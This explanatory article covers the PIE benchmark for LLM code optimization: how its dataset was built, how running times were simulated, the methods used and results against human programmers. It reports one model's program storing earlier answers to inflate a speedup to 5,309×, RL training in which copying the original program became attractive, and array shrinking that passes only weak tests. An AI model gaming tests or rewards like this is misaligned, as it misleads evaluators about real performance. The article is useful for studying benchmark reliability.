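# PIE (Performance-Improving Edits): did language models optimize code better than human programmers?

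## What did PIE test, and where did its programs come from?

PIE (Performance-Improving Edits) is a dataset of slower and faster C++ programs and a benchmark that tests whether a large language model can make a working program run faster. In *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*, Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023) reported that their best model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 trained further on such programs, reached a mean speedup of 6.86× with eight tries per program. The programmers who wrote the originals reached 3.64× with their own later versions.

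Speedup here means the old running time divided by the new one, so a 2× speedup halves the running time. The researchers came from the University of Pennsylvania, Carnegie Mellon University, Google and Google DeepMind. They started from the premise that as Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, comes to an end, more of the gains in speed have to come from software.

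In PIE, a model receives a slow program, without the statement of the problem it solves, and writes a complete replacement. The replacement has to give the right output on every test, and after that only running time counts.

### What a compiler leaves to the programmer

C++ programmers already have an automatic optimizer in the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. An optimizing compiler also improves the code as it translates. For example, it deletes calculations whose results the program never uses, or unrolls a short loop so that the processor spends less time on counting and jumping. Kim, Hahn and colleagues (2025), whose later system *ECO* was tested on PIE, describe such methods as effective against small, well-defined waste but weak against the larger causes of slowness, which are the choice of algorithm or data structure.

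The PIE paper's standard example is a program that reads a number N and prints the sum of the numbers from 1 to N. The slower version adds the numbers one at a time in a loop, so its work grows in proportion to N. The faster version prints N(N+1)/2, which takes three arithmetic operations whatever N is. For N = 10,000, both print 50,005,000, but the slower version needs ten thousand additions to do it.

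Some compilers can replace a loop this simple on their own, but even this case shows why the programmer usually has to decide. With ordinary 32-bit integers, the two versions can give different results, because the product n(n+1) is too large to store from N = 46,341, while the loop's running total fits up to N = 65,535. The replacement is safe or unsafe depending on how large N can get, and you can't tell that from the code alone.

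Kim and colleagues give examples of the other choices left to the programmer, which include algorithms, data structures and library calls. A recursive function for the Fibonacci numbers calculates the same values repeatedly, and an algorithm that stores earlier results in a table avoids this. For data structures, a fixed array can replace a resizable list whose length never changes. For library calls, C++'s usual input and output commands, `cin` and `cout`, are slower than the older `scanf` and `printf`. When they ran a set of detection rules over their test programs, most of the bottlenecks they found involved library calls, chiefly slow input and output, and inefficient algorithms also made up a large portion. This counts bottlenecks rather than the time lost to each, and changing an algorithm may save nearly all of a program's running time, while changing an input command may save only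 a little.

### Contest programs and the CodeNet archive

Studying such choices requires many programs that do the same job at different speeds, and competitive programming produces them in bulk. A contestant reads a problem statement, which specifies the input format, the required output and a time limit, and submits a program to a website called an online judge. The site runs the program on test inputs and returns a verdict, such as "accepted", "wrong answer" or "time limit exceeded". Contestants can submit again, and some keep doing so after they have a correct solution.

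IBM (2021) gathered submissions of this kind into a research archive, Project CodeNet, with about 14 million code samples in 55 programming languages. They come from two judges, AIZU Online Judge and AtCoder. *Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation* (2026) puts the number of problems at 4,053 and reports that many of the C programs contain errors, do not compile or are too small to time meaningfully. The Next Web (2021) noted that the archive holds incorrect answers as well as correct ones. *CodeNet* (2021), IBM's own description of the archive, stresses its extensive metadata, which was the valuable part for PIE. The metadata links each program to a user and a problem, so it is possible to follow one person's attempts at one problem over time.

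Contest programs suit a benchmark because their correctness can be tested automatically and thousands of people have independently solved the same problems. But the programs are small. Half of the slower programs in PIE's test set are no longer than 362 tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text), and each is a self-contained program that reads input and prints an answer. PIE doesn't include large software that has many files and depends on other systems.

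### From submissions to slow–fast pairs

Shypula and colleagues took all the C++ programs that one person had submitted for one problem and put them in order of date. They dropped every program that the judge had not accepted, whether for a wrong answer or for running out of time. From what remained, which they call a trajectory, they formed every possible pair of an earlier and a later program, and kept a pair only if

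(earlier time − later time) / earlier time > 10%.

The times in this formula come from a simulated processor, because the running times stored in CodeNet proved inconsistent.

In a hypothetical example, a contestant submits four programs for a problem, and the judge rejects the first for a wrong answer. The three accepted programs, A, B and C in order of submission, run in 200, 190 and 80 milliseconds.

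| Pair | Reduction in time | Speedup | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 5% | 1.05× | no |
| A → C | 60% | 2.5× | yes |
| B → C | 58% | 2.4× | yes |

One real improvement, from B to C, has produced two slow–fast pairs with the same fast program. Three accepted programs give three candidate pairs, and ten give 45. People who revise a lot, and problems whose solutions are often revised, therefore have more weight in the data.

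The rule compares a program only with the same person's earlier attempt, so the faster program in a pair may still be slow by other programmers' standards. The rule also doesn't require the programmer to have been trying to optimize, so someone who came back a month later to practise a new technique and happened to write faster code also produced a pair.

### The split by problem

Shypula and colleagues divided the pairs into three parts: one for training models, one for checking progress during development (validation) and one for the final test. No problem appears in more than one part.

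| Part | Pairs | Problems | Pairs per problem | Median tokens, slower program | Median tokens, faster program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 77,967 | 1,474 | 53 | 417 | 372 |
| Validation | 2,544 | 77 | 33 | 180 | 110 |
| Test | 978 | 41 | 24 | 362 | 319 |

(The main text of the paper gives 982 test pairs; its appendix gives 978, and most later users of the full C++ test set have worked with about that number.)

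PIE's training and test sets contain different problems. If the pairs had been split at random, A → C in the example above could have landed in the training set and B → C in the test set, and a model could have scored well by reproducing C from memory. Even without a shared successor, a model trained on fifty fast solutions to a problem would hardly need to analyse a new slow one. *LLM Program Optimization via Retrieval Augmented Search* (Anupam, Shypula and Bastani, 2025) likewise notes that splitting by problem makes the training and test programs differ in what they compute, not just in how they are written.

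The protection covers only the training that researchers add with PIE, not the original training of a model such as GPT-3.5, whose data may have included public solutions to some of the 41 test problems.

### Nearly half of the test set is one problem

The 978 test pairs come from only 41 problems, an average of 24 each, but hardly any problem has close to that number. Kim and colleagues found that a single problem supplies 481 of the pairs, or 49%, and that three problems together supply more than 600.

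This imbalance affects how informative a mean speedup is. Suppose a model made the programs for the largest problem ten times faster and achieved nothing on the other 40 problems. Its mean speedup over the test set would be 5.4×, which would look like broad skill even though the model had improved programs for only one problem. The human figures rest on the same 978 pairs, so the imbalance does not by itself favour either side, but a comparison of the two averages depends largely on how each side did on a handful of problems.

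Later researchers have handled this in different ways. Kim and colleagues kept at most ten programs per problem, which left 255 rather than 410 because many of the 41 problems had fewer than ten to begin with. They also cut the tests to ten per problem, partly because simulating the full set can take days. Ou, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *MaxCode*, took the slowest program from each problem, then the second slowest from each, and so on until they had 100, of which they used 68 in their main experiments. Their selection spreads the programs more evenly across problems but favours those with the most room for improvement, so a speedup on their set is not comparable with one on the balanced 255.

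Other papers have not changed the distribution. *PerfCoder* (2025) reports results on all 978 programs. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) addressed faulty data instead. They recompiled and reran every program, excluded those that did not compile or that failed more than five tests or 5% of them, whichever was larger, and then removed any test that a remaining program could not reproduce. This left 878 test programs. A speedup "on PIE" can therefore refer to several different collections, and the number of test programs is the quickest way to tell which.

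### Two versions of the paper

The name also covers two versions of the study. The first, from February 2023, included Python as well as C++ and tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and CodeGen, an openly available family of models from Salesforce. Its rules were looser, and Madaan documents in the repository for *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* that a pair needed an improvement of only 1% by CodeNet's own timing. The earlier program could be one that had exceeded the time limit, in which case the dataset gave it an arbitrarily high running time.

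The repository's sample entry shows how unreliable CodeNet's recorded times could be. It contains two Python programs by the same user. The earlier program repeatedly subtracts K − 1 from a number and counts the steps, while the later one replaces this loop with a single division, rounded up. CodeNet's times show a 39% improvement, but a second measurement in the same entry shows the later program running about 1% slower.

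For the second version, the team dropped Python, replaced the archive's timings with simulated ones and raised the threshold to 10%. They also used the newer models GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and CodeLlama, Meta's openly available model. Shypula and colleagues presented this version as a spotlight poster at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in May 2024, and the results at the start of this section come from it. The Python data stayed in use for a while, however. *Search-Based LLMs for Code Optimization* (2024) used 986 Python test programs from PIE alongside 994 in C++, so PIE results for Python are based on the first version's data.

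## How were correctness and speed measured?

A program's running time on an ordinary computer varies between runs. The operating system interrupts the program to do other work, and the data it needs may or may not already be in the cache, the processor's small store of fast memory. To measure this variation, Shypula and colleagues timed 500 pairs of identical programs with Hyperfine, a tool for precise timing. Every speedup should have been 1×, but the mean was 1.12×, with a standard deviation of 0.36, and the top 5% of pairs showed a speedup of 1.91×.

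Part of this false gain comes from averaging ratios. Suppose the same program takes 100 milliseconds in one run and 200 in another. If the slow run comes first, the speedup is 2×, and if it comes second, 0.5×. Both orders are equally likely, so the average speedup is 1.25×. A benchmark that keeps the fastest of several attempts would inflate the figure further, because it would tend to pick attempts with lucky timings.

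The run times stored in CodeNet are inconsistent. Shypula and colleagues found several submissions of the same template code for one problem, and the recorded times for two of them differ by a factor of 2.44.

The usual remedy is to repeat each measurement many times. Le, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, did this for four other benchmarks, all collections of Python functions. They ran each task's standard solution and its supposedly faster one 30 times each. Only 94 of the 1,538 "faster" solutions, or 6.11%, were significantly faster. They then read 308 of the rest. In 99, the code contained no meaningful improvement, so an earlier difference in timing was probably noise. In the other 209, the improvement looked real but the test inputs were too small to reveal it, so a benchmark needs demanding inputs as well as steady times.

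Timing noise makes small gains the hardest to measure reliably. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a test of this on several machines, using the reference solutions of SWE-Perf, a benchmark of speed improvements to real software projects. Most of these solutions barely changed the running time, and only 11 tasks still met SWE-Perf's own criteria, out of an original 140 according to Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026) in *HPCAgent-Bench*.

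### Simulated running times

Shypula and colleagues avoided the noise by timing the programs in gem5, a simulator from computer architecture research, instead of on a physical processor. gem5 runs a program's instructions on a detailed model of a processor and its memory, and counts the clock cycles they need. Nothing else runs on the simulated processor, so a deterministic program gets the same time in every run. Other researchers can also reproduce the times without owning the same hardware.

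The simulated processor was an Intel Skylake, a design from 2015. The team compiled every program with GCC 9.3.0, a standard C++ compiler, at the optimization level `-O3`. Because the compiler had already optimized both the old and the new program, the speedup measures only what the rewrite added. Timing the dataset took over 42.8 million simulations.

Simulation is very slow. Dutilleul, Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Debugging through Microarchitectural Sensitivity and Causality Analysis*, measured gem5 at an average of 0.11 million simulated instructions per second. At that rate, the PIE team's two-minute limit per simulation would cover about 13 million instructions, which a real processor completes in a few milliseconds. The team excluded tests that ran past the limit. These were presumably among the largest inputs, where a better algorithm helps most, so excluding them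 may have made some improvements look smaller than they are.

The time limit also brings back a little of the variation that simulation was meant to remove. It applies to real time on the computer running gem5, so a program near the limit may finish on a fast computer but time out on a slow one. Shypula and colleagues warn of this in their repository and expect it to affect heavily optimized programs less, since these finish well before the limit.

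### How well the simulator matches a real processor

A repeatable time can still be inaccurate. In *Validation of the gem5 Simulator for x86 Architectures*, Akram and Sawalha (2019) compared gem5 with a real Intel chip from the Haswell generation, which is older than Skylake, using very small programs that each exercise one part of the processor. The simulated number of instructions per cycle was off by 136% on average, partly because gem5 treated floating-point multiplications and divisions as additions, which are much faster than divisions. After they corrected the simulator and tuned its settings, the average error fell below 6%.

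The PIE team used the "Verbatim" version of a ready-made description of Skylake. The project's *configuration details* describe an uncalibrated version, which follows the published specifications, and a calibrated one, which compensates for features missing from gem5, such as a cache for decoded instructions. "Verbatim" is presumably the uncalibrated version.

Dutilleul and colleagues tested a literal description of this kind against a real Skylake-type server chip. Over 228 numerical programs, gem5's cycle counts were off by 87% on average. But the programs' ranking was similar in the simulator and on the chip, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 1 means every pair is in the same order.

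The ranking matters more for PIE than the error in absolute times, because a speedup is a ratio. If a program goes from 120 to 20 milliseconds and the simulator doubles both times, the speedup is still 6×. The error matters when it differs between the two programs. The mislabelled divisions, for example, would have made the simulator understate the speedup from a rewrite that removed many divisions. Such errors probably wouldn't erase a sixfold gain, but a gain of 10% might disappear on a real chip. Neither validation study used contest programs, so their error rates can't be applied directly to PIE's averages.

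### Tests for correctness

Requiring a program to pass every test is a weak check when there are few tests, and CodeNet supplies an average of only four per problem. Shypula and colleagues added language-model-generated tests from AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for solving contest problems. After they removed the slow tests, the median number of tests per problem was 104 in the test set, 75 in the validation set and 82.5 in the training set.

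The paper's analysis of failures gives some idea of how much the extra tests contribute. Of the best model's outputs that didn't count as optimized, about 13% did not compile, 57% compiled but failed at least one test, and 30% were correct but less than 1.1× as fast as the original. Nearly half of the programs that failed a test failed at least 95% of them, so even four tests would usually have caught these. But about one in eight failed no more than a quarter of the tests, and some of these could have passed a small set.

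No number of passed tests proves that two programs always behave the same way. If a program is wrong on one input in a thousand, it has about a 90% chance of passing 104 tests drawn at random. Errors that appear only at extreme values are even easier to miss. For example, code that computes N(N+1)/2 passes every test in which N is small enough that N(N+1) doesn't overflow.

### From running times to scores

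The mean speedup is the arithmetic average of the speedups for every program in the test set. If a model produces no correct version of a program, or only slower ones, the program counts as 1.0×, because a user could keep the original.

The mean speedup across programs can exceed the speedup in their total running time. Suppose the test set has two programs that each take 120 ms. A model cuts one to 20 ms, a speedup of 6×, and fails to improve the other, which counts as 1×. The mean speedup is (6 + 1) / 2 = 3.5×, but the total running time falls only from 240 to 140 ms, a speedup of 1.7×.

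Because the minimum speedup is 1.0×, a broken program counts the same in the mean as one the model left unchanged, so two other measures are needed alongside it. Percent correct is the share of test programs for which the model produced a version that passes every test. Percent optimized is the share for which it produced a correct version at least 10% faster (in practice, a speedup of 1.1× or more).

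The mean speedup can obscure large differences between models. For example, two hypothetical models might each try to optimize ten programs. Both make one program 60× faster, but Model A makes the other nine 1.1× faster, while Model B breaks them.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean speedup (arithmetic) | 6.99× | 6.90× |
| Geometric mean speedup | 1.64× | 1.51× |
| Percent optimized | 100% | 10% |
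| Percent correct | 100% | 10% |

The mean speedups are almost equal, and one program accounts for nearly all of each. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten speedups together and takes the tenth root, gives that program much less weight.

Many researchers now prefer the geometric mean. *HINTPILOT* (Jiang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a geometric mean speedup of 3.53× over `-O3` for a system that adds instructions for the compiler to a program instead of rewriting it. The system was tested on a set of C++ tasks other than PIE, timed on real hardware with ten repetitions. Its result can't be compared directly with PIE's averages, which are arithmetic means and would usually be higher for the same results.

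Budanaz and colleagues also use geometric means, and they count a speedup only if repeated timings show a statistically significant difference. They test each program on inputs that the model has not seen. When they reused the same inputs instead, one model's program stored its earlier answer and returned it again, which gave a speedup of 5,309×, compared with 20× on new inputs. If one program in a test set of 978 had a speedup of 5,309× and the other 977 were unchanged, the arithmetic mean would be 6.4× and the geometric mean 1.01×.

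The score also depends on the number of attempts. In Best@k, a model writes k versions of each program, with some randomness so that the versions differ, and only the fastest correct one counts. Suppose a model writes three versions of a program that takes 120 ms. One takes 15 ms but fails a test, and the other two pass, taking 40 ms and 60 ms. The Best@3 speedup is 120 / 40 = 3×.

Percent correct under Best@8 likewise requires only one of the eight versions to be correct, so it is not the chance that a single version is correct. Simulated times don't vary, so lucky timings can't improve a Best@k result in PIE. A wrong program can still count as correct if it happens to pass the tests, and more attempts make this more likely.

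### What made the programs faster

To find out whether speedups came from better algorithms or superficial tricks, Shypula and colleagues read a random sample of 120 programs their best model had optimized and sorted the changes into four groups.

| Kind of change | Share of changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 34.15% | storing earlier results instead of repeating a recursive calculation |
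| Input and output | 26.02% | replacing `cin` and `cout` with `scanf` and `printf` |
| Data structure | 21.14% | replacing a resizable list with a fixed array |
| Other | 18.70% | removing unneeded initial values, using precomputed constants |

The percentages match 42, 32, 26 and 23 out of 123 changes. The model often made several changes to a program at once, but this total is barely more than one per program, so the groups probably count the main change in each. The percentages don't measure how much time each kind of change saved.

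One of the paper's examples replaces sorting with a single pass. The program reads a list of ranges, each with a start and an end, and prints how many whole numbers lie in all of them. For the ranges 1–8, 3–9 and 2–6, the answer is 4, because only 3, 4, 5 and 6 are in every range. The slower program stores all the starts and all the ends, sorts both lists, and then takes the largest start and the smallest end. The faster one keeps track of these two values as it reads:

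```
largest_start = -1
smallest_end = 1000000000
for each range (a, b):
    if a > largest_start:  largest_start = a
    if b < smallest_end:   smallest_end = b
print max(0, smallest_end - largest_start + 1)
```

With 100,000 ranges, sorting takes about 1.7 million comparisons for each list, while the single pass takes 100,000. The model also replaced `cin` with `scanf` in this program, so the speedup comes from both a better algorithm and faster input.

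In other examples, the model removes work that an experienced programmer would be unlikely to write. One slow program has to print the numbers around a given x. It finds x by counting up from −1,000,000 and checking each number, and it continues to 1,000,000 even after printing the answer. The model's version calculates the first and last numbers directly. Fixing beginners' mistakes like this can produce very large speedups, but such mistakes, though plentiful in contest archives, are presumably rarer in professional software.

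In 10 of the 120 programs, the speedup came from making arrays smaller, and Shypula and colleagues caution that these gains may be spurious. If a program begins by filling an array of a million elements, shrinking the array to a thousand saves time. But if the problem allows inputs that need the full million, the new program is wrong and passes only because no test input is large enough. The model can't check which inputs are allowed without the problem statement.

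A similar-looking change can be safe. One slow program in the paper calculates the factorial of every number up to about 100,000 and then prints only one. The model's version stops at the number it needs, which saves work without assuming anything about the size of the input.

The ten doubtful programs make up 8% of the sample, but their share of the average speedup could be larger or smaller, depending on how much time each one saved.

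## How were the models adapted, and what did each method add?

GPT-4 reached a mean speedup of 1.31× when Shypula and colleagues gave it only an instruction to make the program faster. Adding examples of similar programs to the prompt raised this to 3.93×. GPT-3.5, an older model, reached 6.86× after further training. All figures from the PIE paper are for eight tries per program (Best@8) unless stated otherwise.

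### Instructions, fixed examples and reasoning

The simplest prompt contains the slow program and an instruction to improve its performance. With this prompt, GPT-3.5 reached a 1.54× speedup, more than GPT-4. With one try, 93% of GPT-4's programs were correct but only 8% were at least 10% faster, so it mostly returned working code with little or no speedup.

The team then chose two slow–fast pairs at random from the training set and added them to the prompt for every test program. GPT-4's speedup rose to 1.44×, but GPT-3.5's fell to 1.38×. Shypula and colleagues suggest that reusing the same examples can limit a model to the techniques they show, even when the program needs a different one.

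In chain-of-thought prompting, the model describes a strategy before it writes code. For the loop that adds the numbers from 1 to N, it might first suggest using the formula. With this method, GPT-3.5 reached a 1.60× speedup, the best result without similar examples or training, and GPT-4 reached 1.58×. The method also led to more mistakes, and GPT-4's share of correct programs with one try dropped to 63%.

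### Retrieving similar programs

Retrieval-based prompting chooses different examples for each program. An embedding model, the C++ version of CodeBERTScore, converts every program into a list of numbers, so that similar programs have similar lists. The system finds the four slow programs in the training set closest to the one it has to optimize and puts them in the prompt with their faster versions.

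The retrieved programs never solve the same problem as the test program, because PIE's training and test problems don't overlap. But different problems can have similar solutions. For example, a fast program for choosing items under a weight limit may help the model optimize a program for making change from coins, since both can store the results for smaller totals.

Sometimes much less carries over. In one of the paper's examples, the slow program shortens a string to a given length by deleting characters one at a time and then adds three dots. Its nearest neighbour in the training set counts runs of identical characters. The neighbour's faster version replaces a stack with a counter and reads its input with `getchar`, a quick way to read single characters. Of these two changes, only the input method might help the string-shortening program.

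With four retrieved pairs, GPT-4 reached a 3.93× speedup and optimized 76% of the test programs. CodeLlama 34B (34 billion parameters) reached 2.43×, up from 1.30× with chain-of-thought prompting. The choice of examples mattered far more than their number. GPT-4 reached 3.95× with two retrieved pairs, compared with 1.44× with two fixed pairs.

### Training on fewer, better pairs

Fine-tuning trains the model to predict, token by token, the programmer's faster version of each slow program in the training data. It adjusts the model's parameters to make that version more likely. After fine-tuning, the prompt needs no examples.

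CodeLlama 13B reached a 2.71× speedup after training on all 77,967 pairs, but 3.43× after training on a high-quality subset of only 4,085. The full set has two weaknesses. An improvement of just over 10% is enough for a pair to qualify, so the set mixes small changes with drastic ones and doesn't indicate which are better. The pairs also cover only 1,474 problems, and some problems supply far more pairs than others.

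For the subset, the team took the pairs with the largest speedups and allowed at most four per problem. This addressed both weaknesses at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The model also went through the full set only once, but trained on the subset until it stopped improving. CodeLlama 13B did better with the subset only when it was allowed repeated tries. With one try, the full set was slightly ahead, at 1.52× to 1.43×.

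Fine-tuning with LoRA takes less compute because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, but CodeLlama 13B reached only a 1.17× speedup with it on the same subset. Shypula and colleagues think LoRA may work best when a model already has some skill at the task, which CodeLlama lacked.

Because OpenAI charged for training, the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 only on the small subset. Its speedup rose from 1.54× with plain instructions to 6.74×, the largest gain in the study. CodeLlama 13B reached about half that speedup when fine-tuned on the same pairs, so the result depended heavily on the model as well as the data.

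### Asking for ten out of ten

Performance-conditioned generation keeps the full training set but gives the model a score for each solution's speed. The fastest tenth of the solutions to a problem get a 10, the next tenth get a 9, and so on. The score compares a program with everyone's solutions to the problem, unlike the slow–fast pairs.

During training, the prompt includes the score of the faster program the model must predict. At test time the score is always 10, and the prompt begins "This is a slow program we want to optimize to score 10/10". The slow program follows, then a heading that repeats the score and introduces the optimized version.

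This raised CodeLlama 13B's speedup from 2.71× to 5.65× on the same training pairs. But the share of test programs for which the model produced a correct version fell from 75.46% to 70.96%, and from 55% to 39% when it had only one try.

The team suspected that asking for a perfect score of 10 left the model with too few ways to rewrite a program. To check, they used the smaller CodeLlama 7B to generate six versions of each program. When they asked for a 10 all six times, 59.95% of programs had at least one correct version. When they asked twice each for a 10, a 9 and an 8, the share rose to 64.36%, which supports their explanation.

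### Synthetic programs

Human-written pairs of slow and fast programs are limited, so the team also had GPT-3.5 write new programs, a method they call self-play. They gave it two contest problems with a solution to each, and asked for a third program that takes the same input as the second solution, produces different output, and is as novel as possible.

From 10,000 attempts, the team got 6,553 programs that were not already in PIE. They ran these on test inputs to identify programs that behaved identically, and counted 3,314 distinct ones. A GPT-3.5 model already fine-tuned on PIE then wrote faster versions. The team kept a pair only if the new version was at least five times faster, and kept at most three programs with the same behaviour. This produced 1,485 pairs, which they added to the 4,085 human-written pairs.

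The extra synthetic data raised GPT-3.5's speedup only from 6.74× to 6.86× with repeated tries, but from 2.70× to 3.02× with a single try. To test whether this was just the effect of more data, the team trained another model on a similar number of human-written pairs, up to eight per problem, and its single-try results got worse. The variety of the synthetic programs therefore seems to have helped, though mostly when the model had only one try.

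| Method | Model | Speedup, Best@1 | Correct, Best@1 | Speedup, Best@8 | Optimized, Best@8 | Correct, Best@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | GPT-4 | 1.15× | 93.25% | 1.31× | 21.17% | 98.77% |
| Instructions | GPT-3.5 | 1.20× | 80.67% | 1.54× | 39.16% | 98.77% |
| Fixed examples | GPT-4 | 1.25× | 82.82% | 1.44× | 36.40% | 98.98% |
| Chain of thought | GPT-3.5 | 1.25× | 65.95% | 1.60× | 43.05% | 91.72% |
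| Retrieval | CodeLlama 34B | 1.34× | 30.57% | 2.43× | 42.54% | 73.62% |
| Retrieval | GPT-4 | 2.53× | 79.35% | 3.93× | 76.07% | 95.71% |
| Fine-tuning, all pairs | CodeLlama 13B | 1.52× | 55.42% | 2.71× | 43.76% | 75.46% |
| Fine-tuning, high-quality subset | CodeLlama 13B | 1.43× | 70.55% | 3.43× | 47.75% | 85.07% |
| Fine-tuning, all pairs with scores | CodeLlama 13B | 2.95× | 38.55% | 5.65× | 66.56% | 70.96% |
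| Fine-tuning, high-quality subset | GPT-3.5 | 2.70× | 59.10% | 6.74× | 86.71% | 95.40% |
| Fine-tuning, subset and synthetic pairs | GPT-3.5 | 3.02× | 61.55% | 6.86× | 87.63% | 95.09% |

More than half of the best model's speedup came from the extra tries. With one try, nearly four in ten of its programs were wrong, so the model is useful only with tests that can reject the wrong ones. The paper reports no GPT-3.5 model trained with performance scores, so it is unclear whether the scores would have helped the best model as much as they helped CodeLlama.

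### Where the best model failed

Of the best model's unsuccessful versions, 30% were correct but not fast enough: 10% were slower than the original, 9% ran at the same speed, and 11% were faster by less than the required 10%.

Longer programs were somewhat harder to rewrite correctly. Program length had a correlation of −0.26 with the model's accuracy and −0.11 with speedup. Both are weak, and contest programs are short to begin with, but the correlations suggest that length makes errors harder to avoid more than it makes improvements harder to find. Shypula and colleagues propose adding methods from automatic program repair to fix the incorrect rewrites.

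### Newer models on PIE

Adaptation still made a large difference when later researchers tested stronger models. The three studies below differ in which programs they used, how many versions a model could write and how many tests each program had to pass, so gains within a row are more informative than differences between rows.

| Study | Model | Instructions only | With the study's method | Versions tested per program | Programs | Tests per program |
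|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PerfCoder* | GPT-5 | 1.96× | 4.82× | 1 | 978 | 20 |
| Kim and colleagues | o4-mini | 1.99× | 7.81× | 5 | 255 | up to 10 |
| *LLM Program Optimization via Retrieval Augmented Search* | DeepSeek 3.2 | 2.89× | 9.18× | 32 | 973 | 5 |

Models have also improved without adaptation. GPT-5 achieved a 1.96× speedup with one try, compared with 1.15× for GPT-4 in the original study, though GPT-5's programs were checked with fewer tests. GPT-5 and DeepSeek 3.2 both date from 2025, and none of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026, which may need less adaptation or none.

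In *PerfCoder*, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reads the slow program and lists suggested changes, and GPT-5 then writes the code. The researchers first trained the small model on 5,000 pairs of slow and fast programs, each with a description of why the fast one was faster. They chose these pairs to include rarer kinds of optimization. If a programmer's final version took more than twice as long as the best known solution, the researchers replaced it with that solution.

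The planner then underwent reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The planner wrote four plans for each program, and a separate 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5, turned each plan into code. A faster program scored the square of its speedup, so a 2× speedup scored 4 points and a 4× speedup scored 16. A program that didn't compile scored −100.

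Qwen2.5's speedup rose from 1.50× to 3.03× when it used the trained planner's plans, but fell to 1.32× when it wrote and followed its own, so planning alone did not explain the gain. GPT-5 also benefited from the trained planner's plans, although it was not used to train the planner.

The same study applied PIE's original fine-tuning method to a newer small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. Fine-tuned on the high-quality subset, the model reached an average speedup of 1.98× with one try, about the same as GPT-5 with plain instructions. It optimized 33% of the programs, compared with 53% for GPT-5, so its average came from larger gains on fewer programs.

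**Retrieval by explanation.** Kim and colleagues argue that a slow–fast pair doesn't show a model why the change helped, so they had a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, write an explanation for each of the 4,085 high-quality pairs. For a new program, the model describes what makes it slow, and the system retrieves the pairs whose explanations are most similar to that description. The system also uses fixed rules to detect known problems, such as a recursive function that doesn't store its results, and adds a diagnosis to the prompt.

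The only baseline for o4-mini was plain instructions, so its jump in speedup from 1.99× to 7.81× doesn't show how much better the full method is than ordinary retrieval. Tests on Qwen2.5-Coder 7B did compare the two, with a speedup of 1.44× from instructions, 2.51× from retrieval by code similarity and 3.26× from the full method. The extra guidance also raised the speedup of the smallest model tested, which has 3 billion parameters, but its share of correct programs fell from 55% to 38%. Outside PIE, on 300 programs from the contest site Codeforces, the method raised o4-mini's speedup from 1.41× to 4.55×.

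**Repeated retrieval.** The method in *LLM Program Optimization via Retrieval Augmented Search* improves a program over four rounds:

1. The model describes the program's algorithm in one sentence.
2. The system retrieves eight slow–fast pairs whose slow programs have similar descriptions.
3. The model rewrites the program eight times, using a different pair each time.
4. The system keeps the fastest version that passes the tests and starts the next round from it.

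A description can match two programs that use the same algorithm even if their code looks different. It can also change between rounds, so once a program has a better algorithm, its new description can match better examples.

Most of DeepSeek 3.2's gain came from retrieval. PIE's original retrieval method, with 32 tries, raised the model's speedup from 2.89× to 7.03×. Repeating that retrieval over four rounds gave 7.62×, and searching by description raised it to 9.18×. The first round of the full method, with only eight versions, reached 8.03×.

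To check for errors that five tests might miss, the researchers used a formal verification tool to compare ten of the optimized programs with their originals. Eight were equivalent, and the other two differed only in minor details such as extra line breaks. This is reassuring, but the researchers could only check programs simple enough for the tool to handle.

**Search with written feedback.** In Ou and colleagues' tests on 68 programs, taking the best of 64 versions written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a median speedup of 1.32×. Having Claude write several versions in each round and refine the fastest in the next raised the median to 1.42×. When Claude also wrote a critique after each attempt and could see the earlier attempts, the median reached 1.74×. These figures are much lower than the means in the table, partly because a few huge speedups can't inflate a median.

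In September 2026, Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on PIE with reinforcement learning. The reward was the speedup in gem5, or zero if the program was incorrect. Before training, 74.4% of the model's rewrites were wrong and only 2.1% were both correct and faster. This made copying the original program attractive, since a copy always earned a reward of 1.

With two standard training methods, which maximize the average reward, more than 98% of the model's programs were correct, but even the best of 1,024 versions was no faster than the original. The team's own method, TailRL, gives extra weight to rare attempts with high rewards. The model trained with it made more mistakes but reached a mean speedup of 7.7× when it could write 1,024 versions of each program. It had far more tries than the eight in the original study, but only about an eighth as many parameters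 as CodeLlama 13B.

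## Did the models outperform human programmers?

With eight tries per program, PIE's best model sped up contest programs more, on average, than the programmers who wrote them did in their later submissions. The model needed 40 tries to match the fastest human submission to each problem, and it then led by less than 1%.

| Human baseline | Human speedup | Model's tries per program | Model's speedup |
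|---|---|---|---|
| Same programmer's later version | 3.66× | 1 | 3.02× |
| Same programmer's later version | 3.66× | 8 | 6.86× |
| Fastest submission by anyone | 9.56× | 8 | 6.86× |
| Fastest submission by anyone | 9.56× | 40 | 9.64× |

The two baselines can differ greatly for the same program. Suppose a contestant's program takes 200 milliseconds and their later version takes 80. The same-programmer speedup is 2.5×. If the fastest program that anyone submitted for the problem takes 20 milliseconds, the fastest-human speedup is 10×.

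### Against the same programmer

The model's 6.86× speedup is almost twice the 3.66× that Shypula and colleagues report for individual programmers (3.64× elsewhere in the paper). With eight tries, GPT-4 with retrieved examples also narrowly passed the human figure, at 3.93×, and CodeLlama 13B trained with performance scores reached 5.65×.

With one try, none of the models outperformed human programmers. The best model achieved an average speedup of 3.02× and fell short mainly because it was unreliable. It made only about 46% of the programs at least 10% faster, and the rest count as roughly 1×. The programs it did improve must therefore have averaged about 5.4×, though they may have been the ones with the most room for improvement.

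Comparing the model's eight tries with one human revision is less unfair than it may look, because contestants could also resubmit and PIE discarded their rejected attempts. Unlike the model, they also had the problem statement, which included the limits on the input.

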